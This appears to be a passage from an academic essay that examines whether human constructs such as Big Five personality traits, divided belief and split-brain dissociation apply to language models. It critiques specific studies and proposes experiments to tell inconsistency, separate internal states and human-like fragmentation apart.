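Personality tests are the best-studied attempt to transfer a human construct to language models. The largest study, *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original human items did not reach an acceptable standard, but items adapted for models could. The study then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

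Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. This makes the questionnaire nearly useless for telling models apart, but it doesn't prove that the test is invalid. A valid test would also give similar scores to models with similar personalities, and companies may well train their models towards similar personalities. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that the further training had moved the scores towards socially desirable traits.

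The correlations between traits are stronger evidence against the analogy. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. A model's score on one therefore accounts for at least about 85% of the variation in another, so the questionnaire isn't measuring four separate things. Models could produce this result by generally approving of desirable statements or by preferring one end of the scale. Either way, they lack the pattern of relations between traits that gives the Big Five their meaning in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already failed to find the human five-factor structure in earlier models.

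Other tests have had similar problems. When researchers tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views, the scores were moderately reliable across different items and prompts. But the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters and attributed a substantial share of the explained variation in psychological scores to features of the prompt. Those models are small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

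In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues also compared models' responses with six defining characteristics of personality and found that they fully met none of them. This argument is weaker than the one from the data. If the definition describes people, a model's failure to meet it may not show whether a different set of traits would describe models well.

These results should make researchers more cautious about applying human constructs to language models, but they don't rule out applying the concept of divided belief. The Big Five describe broad differences between individuals, whereas the drug test compares two uses of one fact by one model. The drug test could succeed even if no human personality trait applies to language models.

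### Three conclusions of increasing strength

Disputes about dissociations often mix up three claims. A researcher can establish the first without the second, or the second without the third.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers are inconsistent | The contradiction concerns the same patient and dose, and recurs in fresh conversations | It disappears in new runs, or pharmacists judge the answer and the plan compatible |
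| Two states guide the answers | Changing one state alters only the direct answers, changing the other alters only the plans, and one degree of belief can't explain the results | One belief, with different caution in each task, predicts new results as well |
| The states are divided as in humans | People and models show the same new effects, which a theory of human fragments predicts and copying doesn't | The predicted effects appear in people but not in the model, or have different causes |

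We can draw the first conclusion without a theory of mind or belief. Most published mismatches between what models say and what they do, including those in the dispute about self-reports and behaviour, support conclusions of this kind.

For the second, the experimenter has to intervene on the model, not just probe it. Millière and Buckner (2026) give an example in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information. In the drug test, the experimenter would need two such interventions with opposite effects, both specific to the danger of this pair.

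Two states that meet this standard might still be nothing like human fragments. The third conclusion requires a theory of how human belief is divided and a prediction from it that could fail. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, the mind resolves contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments. An experimenter could teach pharmacy students and a model about two invented drugs, using leaflets that call the combination dangerous and case reports that call it safe. The experimenter would then give both a new case report about a patient harmed by the combination. If the students and the model both have fragments tied to the type of text, the new report should correct their plans but change their contradictory answers to direct questions less, or not at all.

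Suppose the students corrected both but the model corrected only its plans. The model would have a division that the students lack, so the analogy would fail, though the evidence for two states in the model might still be good. If the students also corrected only their plans, the analogy would become much stronger. The students and the model should get the same materials and a comparable amount of practice, for the reason Lampinen's experiment illustrates. The model's circuits need not resemble a brain, since the theory is about how beliefs interact.

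### The claim of a "computational split-brain syndrome"

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that language models can explain procedures they can't reliably carry out because separate pathways handle explanation and execution. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it comes from the models' design and training, so larger models or better prompts won't remove it.

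The name refers to patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient sees an object only on the left, the half of the brain that controls speech may not receive the information, so the patient may deny seeing anything while the left hand picks out the object. Hesse's causal requirement is easy to meet for these patients because we know what the surgeon cut. For the analogy to work, something comparable to that cut must separate explanation from execution in a language model.

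Zhang first presents a set of examples as evidence. When asked to compare 9.9 with 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 was larger. But when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, worked through the same two numbers and concluded that 9.90 was larger. If this happens repeatedly, the model's answers are inconsistent.

The two prompts differ in other ways, though. Explaining led the model to line up the digits and compare them one at a time, whereas it could answer the direct question before taking those steps. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a sum in their head but solves it with pen and paper. The question is also ambiguous, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. GPT-4o mentioned software versions when it gave the wrong answer, so it may have been comparing version numbers instead of decimals.

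Zhang then examined LLaMA2-7B-chat, an open-weight model, using 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations. Each problem appeared as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts…"), as an equation (56 × 76 = 4256) and as a short story, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang recorded the model's internal representation of each text and measured the distances between the average representations of the three types. The equations and stories were fairly close together, and the instructions were far from both.

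This result can't show that separate pathways handle the two tasks. The equations and stories already included the answer, so the model didn't have to calculate anything. The instructions also differ from the other texts in wording and purpose, so we would expect a model to represent them differently even if it could perform both tasks perfectly. Zhang would need to show that models make more errors when the distance is larger, or that an intervention on one representation affects explanations but not calculations.

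Published tests of reasoning about relationships provide other evidence. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Zhang's summary table contrasts 79% with 7%, which exaggerates the gap because the 7% comes from a different experiment, in which models had learned invented facts. The celebrity result resembles Egan's example of Lucille, who could use a fact to answer one question but not another. It doesn't involve contradictory beliefs or a failure to follow a rule the model can explain.

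Zhang also offers a theoretical argument, but it wrongly states that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Computer scientists have long known that such circuits can multiply whole numbers. Only tests of a trained language model can show whether it has learned to do so. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring from a model's initial training on next-word prediction that it can only match patterns.

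Newer results count against the claim that the problem is permanent. In one of the puzzles, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often failed to give the correct answer, five. Zhang acknowledges that reasoning models solve this puzzle, and cites a test in which models solved a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, by writing a program that listed the moves.

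Zhang regards tools and written reasoning as ways around the defect, and restricts the analysis to models without them. That restriction is legitimate, but many current models routinely write out their reasoning, so the claim no longer describes how people normally use them. If a model can follow a procedure once it has written down the steps, its explanations do guide its calculations, at least through the text. The decimal errors also come from models that companies have since replaced, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison on current models before calling the defect a feature of language models in general.

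The evidence therefore supports the first conclusion for some older models, but not the second or third. Zhang predicts that the separation between instructions and execution will persist in reasoning models, and testing this could help to test the second conclusion. If a model that compares decimals reliably still has the same separate clusters, the clusters can't by themselves explain why other models get the comparison wrong.
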